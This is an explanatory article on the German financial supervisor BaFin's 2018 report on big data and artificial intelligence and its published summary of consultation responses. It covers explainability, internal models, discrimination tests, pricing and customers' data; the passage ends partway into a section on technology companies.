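# BaFin's consultation on its 2018 report on big data and artificial intelligence

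## What did BaFin ask, and who answered?

The Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) supervises banks, insurers and securities markets in Germany. On 15 June 2018 it published "Big data meets artificial intelligence", a study of about 200 pages on how these technologies could affect the financial system and BaFin's own supervision. BaFin treated the two together, as BDAI, because most of the applications it considered rely on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in existing data and applies them to new data. A month after publication, BaFin invited comments. It received 31 responses and published an anonymised summary of them in February 2019.

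Felix Hufeld, then BaFin's president, explained the reason for the study in an interview that BaFin published as *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He said supervised firms could now store and analyse data in completely different ways, and supervisors had to understand this before they could discuss what it meant for the rules. BaFin brought in three partners. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for data analysis, led the technical work. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, contributed industry knowledge, and PD, a consultancy that works only for its public-sector owners, helped set up and run the project.

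Much of the study concerned developments that had barely begun. The federal government counted 34 insurers that had fully automated certain decisions, mainly on whom to insure and how to settle claims, in a written answer to members of parliament from the liberal FDP (Deutscher Bundestag, *Big Data und künstliche Intelligenz im Versicherungssektor*, 2018). BaFin supervised about 550 insurers at the time. Anything more ambitious was still in trials.

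In a notice at the start of the German original, *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz*, BaFin called the report a "speculative study" and said that the legal assessments in it did not describe BaFin's administrative practice. The final chapter, on supervision, has three themes. Under financial stability and market supervision, BaFin considered new kinds of company and whether trouble at one of them could spread through the market. Under the supervision of firms, it considered how banks and insurers should run and document their systems. The last theme, collective consumer protection, covers prices, discrimination and customers' control over their data.

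BaFin sounded definite on two points. In *Big Data und Artificial Intelligence* (2018), its notice about the study, it wrote that senior management cannot automate or outsource its responsibilities, so management stays responsible for a process however far the firm automates it. BaFin also will not accept a model that a firm presents as an unexplainable black box. The federal government told the Deutscher Bundestag that the study uses "black box" to mean a model for which nobody can trace even the main factors behind an individual decision. It is not obvious how a firm was supposed to reconcile these two positions with the disclaimer on the opening page. The consultation tested them more directly than anything else in the study, and respondents disagreed about the one on black boxes.

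BaFin opened the consultation on 16 July 2018 and, according to its *Consultation on BDAI report* (2018), accepted responses until 30 September. In early December the government told parliament that BaFin was still working through them. BaFin (2019) published the summary in German in its periodical *BaFinPerspektiven* on 28 February 2019, and the English version followed on 21 March. The opinions therefore date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out.

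### The questionnaire

BaFin did not publish the individual responses, but at least three respondents put their own online. vzbv's *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) comes from the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, and BVI's *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) from the German investment fund association. AFME's *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (2018) comes from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body for wholesale banks, which serve companies and other financial firms more than the general public. All three respondents used BaFin's form, so their published responses include its questions.

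There were ten blocks of questions.

| Theme | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Financial stability and market supervision | New business models and companies; links between markets and their participants; technical limits on undesirable developments; systemic importance |
| Supervision of firms | Governance of BDAI; financial crime and misconduct; internal models; information security |
| Collective consumer protection | Risk of discrimination; consumer sovereignty |

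A firm has systemic importance if its failure could endanger the financial system. An internal model is a firm's own risk model, which the supervisor must approve before the firm may use it to calculate how much capital it has to hold. The block on discrimination has a different heading in the German form, where BaFin called it the danger that companies exploit imbalances of information and power. The German heading fits the questions better, since the first concerns companies that charge each customer the most they would pay.

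Each of the ten blocks had two or more questions, a single box for all the answers, and a second box for further comments. Respondents could then use an open question at the end to raise matters that BaFin had missed. They never had to tick yes or no. This suited the discussion BaFin wanted but made the answers hard to count, because someone at BaFin had to decide from a few paragraphs of prose whether a respondent was for or against something.

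In its questions on governance, BaFin asked which applications might need special treatment, and whether, for instance, a firm's chatbot should come under different requirements from the model it uses to manage its liquidity (its ability to make payments when they fall due). BVI answered that a chatbot could be highly critical if a firm used it as its main channel to customers and let it conclude contracts, but not critical elsewhere. It said applications should therefore be classified by their share in the firm's business, not by their function. BaFin did not mention chatbots in its summary, but it recorded the more general view that requirements should depend on how critical a process is.

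In the same block BaFin asked how to set a minimum standard for the explainability of algorithms, perhaps with different levels for different areas of use. The question presupposed that there should be a standard, so a respondent who wanted none had to reject its premise. On consumer protection BaFin asked whether supervisors should make sure that customers who are unwilling or unable to provide more data than the law requires still have access to financial services, and if so how. Unwilling and unable customers are rather different groups, and BVI distinguished between them in its answer.

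BaFin considered only responses that were e-mailed as a Word document in the set format and gave the respondent's name and institution. Respondents could skip any block of questions. BaFin announced that it would publish an anonymised, aggregated evaluation but no individual responses, and that it would decide which questions to pursue partly on the basis of that evaluation. It also stated on the form that its questions did not imply that BDAI was a danger in itself.

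### How BaFin made the summary

Jörn Bartels and Thomas Deckers, two BaFin officials, wrote the summary. They kept the study's three themes. For each topic, they restated BaFin's position in a box and then set out the responses without naming the respondents. If a respondent had made a relevant point under another heading, they moved it. BaFin's *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (2019) lists the respondents as associations, individual institutions, national and international authorities, and academics. BaFin had invited much the same groups in its July notice, *Big Data meets artificial intelligence* (2018). Bartels and Deckers did not disclose how many respondents came from each group.

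The English version uses "industry associations", which is a little misleading because a consumer federation, vzbv, also took part. In the German text, BaFin (2019) used *Interessensverbände* (interest groups), which covers vzbv as well as the fund managers.

Bartels and Deckers gave every response the same weight. They said they could not report representative majorities because the respondents were so different, and they would first have had to decide how much an association should count relative to a single company. They also noted that they had left out details, that BaFin had not yet evaluated any of the statements, and that it would need time to decide which of them should change supervision or regulation. For a first assessment, they referred readers to an interview with Hufeld at the end of the article.

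Yet the phrases "most of the respondents" and "many of the respondents" recur often in what follows. BaFin may have kept a tally, but it published no figures from it, and readers have several reasons to be wary of guessing them.

Nobody outside BaFin knows how many respondents answered a given block. A majority would be 16 if all 31 did, but only six if eleven did. The published responses show that skipping was common enough to matter. vzbv left information security and three of the four blocks on financial stability empty. BVI entered a dash under internal models. AFME had no comment on technical safeguards outside trading venues, and in three other blocks it gave largely the same paragraph, saying that rules should apply to what firms do and not to the technology they use. It is unclear whether Bartels and Deckers counted that paragraph as an answer to each of the three blocks.

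Phrases like "most respondents" are even harder to interpret because every response counts equally. A response from AFME, on behalf of all its members, counts the same as one from a single bank. If an AFME member also sent its own response, its view counted twice. "Most" also shows little about who agreed with whom. Suppose that 20 of the 31 responses came from financial firms and their associations (an invented but plausible number). "Most respondents" could then mean only the industry, and a reader might mistake one side's view for broad agreement.

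"Many" respondents may not be a majority. For example, BaFin said opinions were divided on whether to redefine systemic importance. It attributed one view to "many respondents" but gave no quantity for the other, so either could have had more support. The English translation also often uses "some" for the German *vereinzelt*, which means "in isolated cases". It does this with the wish that supervisors and legislators should support shared platforms for checking customers' identities and risks. The German version is therefore more reliable for judging how many respondents held a view.

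The English version also mistakenly repeats the text of its financial crime box, word for word, in the box that should restate BaFin's position on information security. The German original has the correct text, which discusses how information security risks are growing more complex and how attacks can manipulate the data an algorithm uses.

The summary reliably gives a range of arguments. If BaFin attributed a view to the respondents, at least one of them probably held it, and the summary often includes the reasons as well. But it is close to useless for judging how widespread a view was among German financial firms, let alone among the public.

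### Checking the summary against a response

The three published responses allow only a partial check of BaFin's account. They come from a consumer federation (vzbv), a fund association (BVI) and a wholesale banking association (AFME). That is a fair spread of interests, but none of the three represents insurers, who did take part according to Hufeld, or actuaries or academics. On some topics the responses offer nothing to compare. For example, BaFin described two opposed camps on internal models, but BVI gave no answer, vzbv referred back to its earlier answers and AFME repeated its general paragraph. The same issue of *BaFinPerspektiven* also carries articles by leading figures at the German insurance association and the savings banks association, but these are ordinary magazine articles about digitalisation, not consultation responses.

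One sentence, in the passage on how supervisors might examine BDAI models, can be traced with some confidence. BaFin wrote there that algorithm-based decision systems give financial supervisors "the opportunity but also the obligation" to check that decision processes, and thus large parts of a firm's business, comply with supervisory requirements and civil law. The English version has no attribution, so a reader could take it for BaFin's opinion. The German version uses *ergebe sich*, a verb form that marks reported speech, which shows that BaFin was passing on what somebody else had written.

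That respondent was very probably vzbv, whose response contains the sentence almost word for word, including the phrase about large parts of business practice. Another respondent could have borrowed the same text, but two respondents are very unlikely to have written it independently.

In vzbv's response, the sentence is part of an argument about investment advice in the first block, on new business models. Human advisers and portfolio managers, vzbv wrote, keep no complete record of what they do, so supervisors could only take samples, which left the advisers a good deal of discretion. When an algorithm selects the products, whether a customer or an adviser operates it, that discretion shrinks and supervisors have the opportunity, and in vzbv's view the duty, to check on a much larger scale.

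Bartels and Deckers repeated vzbv's conclusion without its context, so a point about robo-advisers and similar tools became one about algorithmic decisions in finance generally. This is a minor distortion, since elsewhere in its response vzbv wanted supervisors to have control over every BDAI process that prepares or takes a decision about a consumer. The more serious omission is vzbv's next sentence, in which it proposed that such systems be licensed and then continuously monitored, with each step in a decision fully documented. BaFin reported that respondents rejected a supervisory approval process for BDAI applications, saying it would stifle innovation, but did not mention that one of the 31 respondents had asked for such a process.

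## Who is responsible for an automated decision, and how far must it be explained?

BaFin reported no respondent who thought a machine could be responsible for its own decisions. Respondents also clearly expected humans to stay responsible when supervisors such as BaFin use these technologies themselves. They disagreed about how much a firm must be able to explain and whether it needs new rules for that.

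In the 2018 report, BaFin wanted firms to document automated processes appropriately. It thought they might also need an automated counterpart to the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks an important decision. Hufeld's reason, given in BaFin's July 2018 interview, was that supervisors and firms can detect errors early and intervene only if they can track how a process reaches a decision. On this view, accountability depends on explanation. A manager who cannot find out why a system refused a loan can still take the blame for the refusal, but is unlikely to know whether it was a mistake.

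### Are the existing rules enough?

According to BaFin, most respondents considered the existing supervisory rules broadly adequate. They argued that a BDAI application is not necessarily riskier than other processes, so a firm can treat its introduction like any other process change. German insurers, for example, must already analyse operational risks before they introduce or substantially change a product, process or system. Firms that buy a system from a supplier usually come under the outsourcing rules and stay liable for the system.

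Respondents wanted BaFin to clarify how some of the rules apply to BDAI, but insisted that it must not relax requirements just because a process is complex. Their wish for guidance makes "adequate" a weaker endorsement of the rules than it sounds. A duty to document a process appropriately leaves much undecided until somebody specifies what the documentation of a self-learning system should contain, so guidance alone could change practice considerably.

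AFME made the fullest published case against changing the law. It argued that EU law already covers BDAI because firms must achieve certain outcomes, such as detecting market abuse, whatever internal process they use. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls and resilient systems. AFME read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people a right to understand how a firm reached an automated decision from their data. It also cited the European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance, which cover risk management and the duties of senior managers. AFME added that firms should already be assessing each use of BDAI from design to later modifications, including how much transparency that use needs.

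That would leave the judgement about transparency largely with the firm, and vzbv did not trust firms with it. It wrote that many companies refuse to reveal how BDAI contributes to their decisions and often invoke trade secrets. vzbv wanted a state-backed control system that could make firms disclose the logic of a decision. The system might combine an algorithm or AI officer inside each company, a broader freedom of information act, and public bodies such as BaFin. The controllers could order a firm to change its data or algorithm or, as a last resort, ban the application. vzbv did not expect intervention everywhere, and suggested criteria for when to intervene, such as the potential for discrimination or serious harm to consumers. To protect genuine trade secrets, it proposed patents, copyright rules or examination behind closed doors.

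vzbv was also the only one of the three published respondents to worry about who pays. If nobody can see into a process, and several companies contribute to it, a consumer may be unable to show who caused a loss and end up bearing it. vzbv therefore wanted legislators to close gaps in contract and tort law, and consumers to have one clear contact wherever in the chain the fault arose.

BaFin also reported a more technical proposal, that firms could run several sub-systems that check one another. Self-learning sub-systems would usually need different learning methods and, if possible, different training data, because systems that learn the same way from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Respondents also suggested outlier mining, a search for unusual decisions that may be wrong. They proposed algorithm officers and data ethics commissions within firms, but warned that responsibilities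 must stay clear. The warning seems right, because senior management could easily blame an algorithm officer when something goes wrong. BVI saw no need to prescribe such arrangements for a firm's top management, and expected companies to put suitable people in charge on their own initiative once BDAI became critical to their business.

vzbv's request for an approval process is not in the German text of the summary either. BaFin (2019) came closest in its passage on discrimination, where it mentioned one response calling for a state control system for all BDAI algorithms, in finance and elsewhere. This may have been vzbv's, but a power to inspect systems is different from a requirement to approve them before use. vzbv's milder ideas fared better, since the algorithm officers and ethics commissions in the summary resemble its own proposals.

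The German text also helps to show who opposed approval. In the English version, "the respondents" are against it, which suggests all of them were. In German, BaFin named no opponents and put the objection in a passage on the views of "a number of" respondents who considered explainability an unreasonable demand. Besides fearing for innovation, they objected that approval would put financial firms at a disadvantage against unregulated bigtech companies.

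### Explaining a model and explaining a decision

BaFin reported that respondents distinguished between explaining the general model a firm uses and explaining a single decision the model produced. Respondents also said that the explainability of a machine-learning model depends on how complex its methods and data are. They thought explaining the single decision mattered most in dealings with customers, who often ask for reasons. For example, somebody who fails a credit check because the bank has the wrong income on file needs to know that income was the problem before they can correct it.

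Those in favour of explanation wanted an audit trail, a record from which others can reconstruct the steps of a decision. Among the published responses, only vzbv's argues for one, in its answer on financial crime. vzbv hoped the record would help to locate errors in an algorithm's design, programming, modelling or data, as well as errors that arise from the interaction between an algorithm and society. A trail for one decision would hardly reveal errors of the last kind, because they appear only across many decisions.

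Many respondents also stressed that people must be able to correct and reverse what a system does, and that firms need procedures for shutting down faulty or outdated applications. Hufeld agreed in his interview on the results, published by BaFin. These safeguards work without a full explanation. If a system suddenly refuses every applicant from one town, a bank can switch it off before looking for the reason.

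Opponents of a general duty to explain algorithms called it an unreasonable restriction. According to BaFin, they considered it difficult or even impossible to trace in detail how some algorithms reach a decision, particularly in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They wanted supervisors to validate results instead, and said firms could provide evidence of how well a model predicts and how stable it is. But they doubted that supervisors should use test scenarios, because a model can adapt so closely to known scenarios that it passes the test and then does badly on real cases. This objection is fair for a fixed set of tests but much weaker if supervisors keep changing the cases, and the government told the Deutscher Bundestag that models should always be given new data.

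Accurate results would not satisfy the first camp, because a model that is right about 97 of 100 customers may pass any reasonable validation and still leave the other three not knowing what to contest.

BVI doubted, on technical grounds, that firms can explain everything. A firm can document the original algorithm, it wrote, but what the system does depends on the training data, sometimes on several million data points. Simple rules can then no longer describe which decisions the system takes and why. BVI found this obvious, because a firm that had such rules could use a simple rule-based system instead. It concluded that explainability can only concern the design of an algorithm and the quality of its results.

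BVI's argument works against a demand to write down the whole model as a short list of rules, but BaFin did not demand that when it refused to accept black boxes. Under the government's definition, it is enough to trace the most important factors behind an individual decision. A credit model with millions of learned values can pass this test if the bank can show that, for one applicant, existing debts mattered most. BVI's conclusion therefore goes further than its premise, because it does not consider individual decisions.

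BVI's stronger point is that the system keeps changing as its data change. To explain a decision from March, a firm may need the version of the model it used in March. This is a reason to keep old versions, which could be expensive, but it does not make explanation impossible.

Some of the disagreement may come from the term "black box". vzbv mostly used it for a system that a company keeps secret but may itself understand well. BVI used it for a system too complex to describe in rules. The government conceded that the term had no sufficient definition for BDAI models, and offered its own two months after the consultation closed. The 2018 report distinguished between explaining a decision and understanding a whole system, but BaFin asked about explainability in its questionnaire without defining it.

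The government said that a black box is by definition incompatible with proper business organisation and with management's ultimate responsibility. Keeping one would be an abuse that BaFin would have to act against. In its December 2018 answer, which the Deutscher Bundestag published as *Big Data und künstliche Intelligenz im Bankensektor* (2018), the government said that BaFin had so far found no such model at a bank. It said the same about insurers.

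This shows at most that nobody had come across a black box, at a time when many applications were still in trials. It is weak evidence that there were none. In the same answer on banks, the government said BaFin had no comprehensive knowledge of how many of them used BDAI. When the members of parliament asked how BaFin could detect black boxes, the government gave the definition and the consequences but no method of detection. BaFin's unit for financial technology had one full-time post for BDAI, although other staff dealt with it in their ordinary supervision.

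### How a firm might explain a complex model

BaFin briefly described two techniques that respondents suggested. The simpler one is to run the old and new models in parallel. A bank could give every loan application to both and compare the results. Staff know which factors the old model uses, so they can look at the cases where the two disagree and see what they have in common. If most involve self-employed applicants, for instance, the new model probably treats irregular income differently. Even when the models agree, they may have reached the same decision for different reasons. The old model also can't help staff understand how the new one uses a factor that the old one never contained.

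The other technique is to approximate the complex model with a simple one, but only for cases very similar to the one being explained. BaFin had already mentioned the best-known version, an algorithm called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), in July 2018. Roughly, the firm makes slightly altered copies of the case and records what the complex model decides about each. It then looks for a simple model that reproduces those decisions and uses it to explain the original one.

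In an invented example, an applicant earns €2,400 a month, pays €700 of that in loan instalments and has been in her job for eight months. The bank's complex model refuses her. The bank then runs ten altered versions of her application through the model. Eight change only her income or her instalments, and the model approves those that leave her at least €1,900 a month after instalments. The other two change only her time in the job, and the model refuses her at six months but approves her at fourteen.

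The bank now tries a simple rule that approves anyone with at least €1,900 left. The rule matches the complex model on nine of the ten applications, but not on the one from someone with fourteen months in the job. The applicant has €1,700 left, so the bank tells her she was €200 short.

Respondents said it was important to define a minimum quality for such an approximation (*Mindestgüte* in German, "minimum validity" in the English version). The bank could use this explanation if BaFin required a 90% match, but not if it required 95%. A threshold would determine whether a simple model resembles the complex one closely enough to count as an explanation, and it would stop firms from offering a convenient explanation that has little to do with their system.

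A required match score would not settle whether the missed case matters. Here it matters a lot to the applicant, who might struggle to pay off debts when she could have waited six months instead. The bank could add time in the job to its rule and match all ten applications, but the explanation would be longer. It could also cheat by leaving out the two applications that change her time in the job. The original rule would then match eight out of eight, raising the score to 100%, but the explanation would be just as incomplete. A supervisor would therefore have to specify how firms must choose the altered cases as well as how good the match must be. Even a perfect match would not show whether the refusal was justified, or whether the model used a factor that the law forbids.

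Local approximation still narrows the dispute considerably, because it does not require the complete set of rules that BVI considered impossible, and it can give a customer something to contest. It is harder to say whether the bank in the example has traced "the most important factors", as the government's definition demands, because it has found one but may have missed another.

### Internal models

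Explanation matters differently for internal models, which need the supervisor's approval. Respondents told BaFin that firms were not yet using BDAI in these models. Because stability is very important in an internal model, respondents expected BDAI to appear first in supporting applications. Some doubted that BaFin could approve a model that adjusts itself as its data change.

Firms must report certain changes to an approved model and may need fresh approval for them. This is hard to apply to a self-learning model, which may change every time new data arrive, whereas a conventional model changes only when somebody decides to change it. BaFin had asked which of the self-learning model's adjustments should count as a model change.

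BaFin described two opposing views. Some respondents wanted to keep the current definition of a model change, because the duty to report a change depends mainly on how it affects risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets weighted by riskiness, used to calculate its required capital), and the technology behind it is secondary. They also saw no need for stricter requirements on explainability, though they accepted that this might need to be reconsidered if big data and AI came to have a material effect on the relevant figures. Others wanted a more flexible approval process with quicker feedback from supervisors. They thought re-estimating a model's parameters should not count as a model change if a procedure built into the model determines when to do it.

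If a bank's model updates itself every month and each update lowers the required capital by 0.5%, the requirement falls by almost 6% in a year. A test based on the effect of each change might never detect this unless the supervisor adds the changes up. Under the more flexible proposal, none of the twelve updates would count as a model change.

One group wanted to keep the existing rules and the other wanted to loosen them, so neither was asking for tighter rules straight away. In return for flexibility, its proponents offered regular, standardised and automated monitoring of BDAI models, with reports to the supervisor. BaFin recorded one main note of caution, a suggestion to examine whether widespread use of BDAI would reduce risk-weighted assets so much that banks gained unwanted capital relief or got around supervisory requirements.

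### Money laundering and information security

BaFin had asked whether it should set standards for how effectively BDAI methods must detect money laundering, since better detection at some firms could push criminals towards others. The vast majority of respondents thought it disproportionate to force firms to use such methods. Many nevertheless favoured general minimum standards, while others considered the existing rules sufficient, especially with the EU's fifth anti-money-laundering directive. BVI could accept minimum standards because they would at least give firms certainty about compliance. AFME supported broad principles for the whole industry, but pointed out that a tool's effectiveness is hard to measure without knowing what it missed.

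The summary includes a proposal for supervisors to run a firm's system on standardised test data. This would partly solve AFME's problem, because supervisors would know what there was to find in the data. In BaFin's German text, supervisors should adapt the data at least once a year, which would also make it harder for firms to tune their systems to the test. The English version obscures this by translating it as "standardised audit records to be reviewed at least on a yearly basis". Such tests could still only cover the kinds of money laundering that supervisors already know about. Respondents therefore also wanted feedback on individual cases from Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit and from prosecutors, so that firms could improve their models.

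BaFin warned in the German edition that longer chains of suppliers and growing volumes of data give attackers more points of entry and leave each company with less control over the data it shares. It also named two kinds of attack on the algorithms themselves. Attackers can manipulate the input so that a model misjudges it (an adversarial attack) or corrupt the data the model learns from (a poisoning attack). BaFin thought big data and artificial intelligence could also help defend against attacks, for example by detecting threats, and hoped that some forms of encryption would let firms analyse data without decrypting them.

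Respondents agreed that BDAI could help against cyber attacks, but they did not expect machine learning on encrypted data to work outside special applications. BVI warned that encryption without proper key management creates a false sense of security. Respondents thought most of the risks were similar to those of other software, so they saw little need for new rules. But BVI wanted a comprehensive testing plan for BDAI systems, partly because a tiny change in the input can cause a drastic change in the output. Attackers can exploit this sensitivity. It also makes a local approximation less reliable, because a simple model cannot easily imitate a system that gives quite different results for two nearly identical customers.

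## What did respondents say about customers' data and technology companies?

An insurer needs data to judge a customer's risk, but it can also use the same data to see how much the customer would pay. In a short paper for a conference in April 2018, BaFin wrote that financial transactions are especially revealing about consumers' willingness to spend, and that companies from outside finance were entering the market to get such data. Its questions about consumers therefore overlap a good deal with those about technology companies.

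### Can a firm charge each customer the most they would pay?

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a customer would pay for something and the price they actually pay. Someone who would pay €50 a month for a policy that costs €40 has a surplus of €10 a month. A firm that knew the customer would pay €50 could try to charge that much.

BaFin's *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates this worry with an imagined online shop that offers every visitor a tailored product at a price just below the most that visitor would pay. Tailoring makes prices harder to compare. A traditional shopkeeper might know his customers just as well, but could hardly charge a rich one more while a poorer one stood at the counter. BaFin objected to different prices for almost the same product when only the customer's willingness to pay differs. It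 did not object to every price difference, since the law requires insurers to charge more for higher risks.

Respondents also distinguished prices based on risk from prices based on how likely customers are to shop around. They pointed out that short-term insurance costs more than a long-term policy because it often covers a risky period. But the distinction is hard to apply even in this example, because a skier who pays €8 to insure a weekend cannot tell whether the price reflects the risk of a broken leg or a guess that people already on the slopes won't shop around.

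According to BaFin, most respondents did not expect BDAI to make it easier to extract consumer surplus. They argued that financial firms compete hard on price, so a firm could take full advantage only if the market failed, for instance through a monopoly or price-fixing. They also said BDAI could help customers compare offers. Others held consumers responsible if a firm exploited data that the consumers themselves had handed over. BVI expected many firms to offer individualised products, which would leave customers a choice and force greedy firms to change their prices in the long run.

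vzbv replied that firms know their customers, the demand and the competition, while customers usually know none of this, and that personalised pricing would widen the gap. It accepted that a rival could undercut inflated personal prices with a single discount price for everyone. But it saw a greater risk where customers are tied to a provider or rarely switch, because they compare fewer prices. vzbv had little faith in comparison websites either, since their operators choose which offers to show and customers often cannot check the ranking.

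The two sides disagree less about the economics than they seem to. Suppose a rival sells the €40 policy, but one customer would pay about €7 to avoid the time and trouble of switching. Her insurer can charge her almost €47 without losing her, but it has to offer the policy for €40 to a neighbour who likes comparing prices. The insurer can do this without a monopoly if it has data that distinguish the two customers. Most respondents may therefore be right that competition stops a firm from taking the whole surplus, but the firm can still take some of it.

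BaFin listed another argument against the worry: customers with a low willingness to pay might be able to buy things they previously could not. vzbv made this point in very similar German, but immediately added that nothing guarantees lower prices for poorer customers. If BaFin took the point from vzbv, it used vzbv's concession as an argument for the other side.

There was little practice to observe in 2018. The government told the Deutscher Bundestag that 34 insurers made some fully automated decisions and eleven offered telematics tariffs, which price car insurance by how the customer drives. BaFin knew of no insurer that sold customer data. It could not say what most insurtechs (technology-minded newcomers to insurance) did with customer data, because most were brokers or IT suppliers outside its direct supervision.

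These figures give little information about personalised prices. The government told the Deutscher Bundestag that customers would find such price adjustments hard to detect. It suggested educating consumers as a countermeasure, perhaps through public warnings, but this is not much help against a price difference they cannot see.

### When does a model discriminate?

A firm can use a customer's characteristic without recording it. BaFin wrote that a firm that knows nine characteristics of a customer may be able to derive a tenth with great precision. For example, a lender that never asks about ethnic origin might infer it from names and addresses. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm can learn to do it from data that already favour one group. BaFin added that researchers had not yet agreed on a mathematical definition of discrimination.

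The definition of non-discrimination in BaFin's account of the responses shows why that is difficult. It treats two tests as equivalent, although a system can pass one and fail the other. Under the first, for a characteristic with two variants, such as smoker and non-smoker, a system is free of discrimination if both groups are equally likely to get a contract on the same terms. Under the second, which BaFin presented as a restatement of the first, an insurer must charge any two customers equally if they match in everything that affects their risk.

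Suppose an insurer has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 are low-risk, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 are low-risk. It offers all low-risk applicants the same contract at the same price and refuses everyone else. The insurer passes the equal-price test because it treats people with the same risk alike, but it fails the equal-chances test because 80% of group A and only 50% of group B get a contract.

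The insurer could equalise the chances by accepting 65 people from each group. It would then have to refuse 15 low-risk people from group A and accept 15 high-risk people from group B, which breaks the rule that equal risks get equal treatment. Charging high-risk applicants more instead of refusing them would still fail the equal-chances test, which requires the same terms. An insurer that distinguishes by risk can pass both tests only if the groups have the same share of low-risk people.

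Smoking is a strange example for the equal-chances test, because a life insurer that charges smokers more would fail it even though smoking affects the risk. Respondents also told BaFin that illegal discrimination is easier to prevent in insurance than elsewhere because, apart from sex, a characteristic may affect the terms only if it is relevant to risk. That rule fits the equal-price test but not the equal-chances test. However, the equal-price test depends on accurate estimates of risk. If a model overestimates the risk of everyone in group B, an insurer can charge equal prices for equal estimates and still be unfair. This is one reason to check whether the data are representative and free of bias, as AFME wanted firms to do.

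Some respondents thought that a firm can rule out illegal discrimination only if its data include the characteristic it must not use. Respondents told BaFin that without data on a characteristic, a firm cannot guarantee that it has no influence on the result, but that a firm with the data can nearly always correct the model. Suppose a bank refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants. Without any record of ethnic origin, it cannot tell whether 150 of the 200 belong to one minority.

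Collecting sensitive data to test for discrimination conflicts with data minimisation. AFME cited the GDPR's rule that firms may use only the personal data necessary for their purpose, and its special protection for data on matters such as ethnic origin, religion and health. A bank can grant loans without knowing applicants' religion, but it may need that information from some of them to show that religion did not affect its decisions. A separate test set from volunteers would ease the conflict, since the bank would not have to ask everyone, but volunteers may not resemble its other customers. BaFin has since reminded firms of their duties to minimise bias under the EU's AI Act, as the legal news service Law360 reported.

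BVI saw no need for additional measures. It argued that a firm has an interest in correcting a system that develops a prejudice, because the firm may otherwise lose profitable business. That incentive exists only when the prejudice reduces profits. If a forbidden characteristic accurately predicts who will cost more or who will accept a higher price, the firm earns more by using it.

Other respondents wanted firms to prove that their systems do not discriminate, and to have them checked regularly by outsiders as well as by their own staff. vzbv called for state-backed control of algorithms partly because of the same concern. BaFin reported that respondents considered retrospective spot checks of individual decisions the only feasible method for now. But spot checks might miss the problem at the bank with 200 refusals, because each refusal could look reasonable on its own.

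BaFin wondered whether precise health forecasts would leave some people unable to afford cover, with taxpayers bearing their risks instead. Respondents wanted a public debate about how finely insurers should distinguish between customers. They noted that finer distinctions can counteract adverse selection, where people who know they are high-risk buy more cover because the price does not reflect their risk. But some feared that dividing customers into ever finer groups would undermine the basic idea of insurance, and respondents also recalled that highly segmented tariffs had not done well in the past.

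### What happens to customers who share little data?

Most respondents told BaFin that financial firms cannot assess risk without data, and that customers who disclose less have a different risk profile and should get different terms. Such customers may have a different risk profile as a group even if many of them individually do not.

Respondents warned that discounts for data could undermine informational self-determination, a person's right to decide what happens to their data. In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, 50 are careful and cost their insurer €400 a year each, while 50 are careless and cost €600 each. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and only covers its costs, everyone pays €500. If 45 careful drivers then install a telematics device and pay €400, the other 55 cost about €580 each on average and must pay that much. Nobody has forced the five careful drivers who value their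 privacy to share anything, but they pay about €180 more than they cost.

One proposal was for legislators, supervisors or the industry itself to draw up a binding list of the data a firm really needs to distinguish between risks. The authorities could then ensure that firms do not turn away customers who consent only to the use of those data. Respondents themselves noted that it was unclear which risk category such customers would belong to. The five careful drivers would gain little from a right to a contract if it cost them €580.

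Other respondents wanted guaranteed access to basic products, modelled on the legal right to a basic payment account. They named health, long-term care, personal liability, occupational disability and motor liability insurance. This would most help people who cannot influence their own risk. Some also wanted the law to require providers to offer non-digital contracts, although respondents found it hard to define what counts as non-digital. Opponents replied that competition already serves customers who share little data, because some providers advertise contracts that require little of it, and that nobody would want products based on obsolete technology.

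BVI proposed a voluntary certificate for data minimisation, which BaFin could develop. Certified firms could show customers that they collect only the minimum data needed for a stated purpose. BVI expected the certificate to make customers more willing to release their data and, if it caught on, to give certified firms a competitive advantage. It would not help people who are unable to provide data. For them, BVI preferred solutions from the firms themselves, because the causes of the problem vary so much.

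vzbv objected to the whole idea of special low-data products. The GDPR already requires data minimisation for every product, it wrote, so supervisors should make sure that firms comply. AFME read the law in the same way but concluded that the GDPR should already keep all processing economical with data. The objection also weakens the case for BVI's certificate, since a firm that collects only the minimum for a stated purpose is merely obeying the law. The certificate would add something only if BaFin set a stricter standard or checked compliance more closely than anyone did already.

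Working with data protection authorities, insurers had published a code of conduct in which they promised to use data only to the extent required. Respondents told BaFin that industry standards like this could become minimum requirements in practice if customers embraced them. However, someone still has to decide which data are "required", and the proposed binding list would do that.

### Is consent enough?

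Most respondents considered data sovereignty, people's control over their own data, highly relevant, but did not think financial supervisors were primarily responsible for it. BaFin named clear information, control over the data after their release, and real freedom of choice as its conditions. To give people that control, BaFin suggested attaching a note to each piece of data stating who may use it and for what. An algorithm could read the data only if the note allowed it, and a log would record every use.

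This could make it much easier to withdraw consent, but it would not make the original consent any freer. vzbv called full consumer sovereignty wishful thinking. It argued that consent works only if people have a real choice and can realistically judge the consequences, and that it loses its force in a concentrated market or under social or financial pressure. vzbv wanted customers to be able to refuse individual functions or uses without losing the whole service. It also wanted the law to limit what firms may do with data, so that even people who are careless with their data are protected from discrimination, exclusion and manipulation. BaFin recorded a similar proposal for a minimum level of protection that applies even after consent.

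### Should technology companies follow the same rules?

Many of the companies with the most customer data are neither banks nor insurers. Respondents told BaFin that search engines, social networks and comparison platforms were moving into business that only specialised and often regulated firms used to do.

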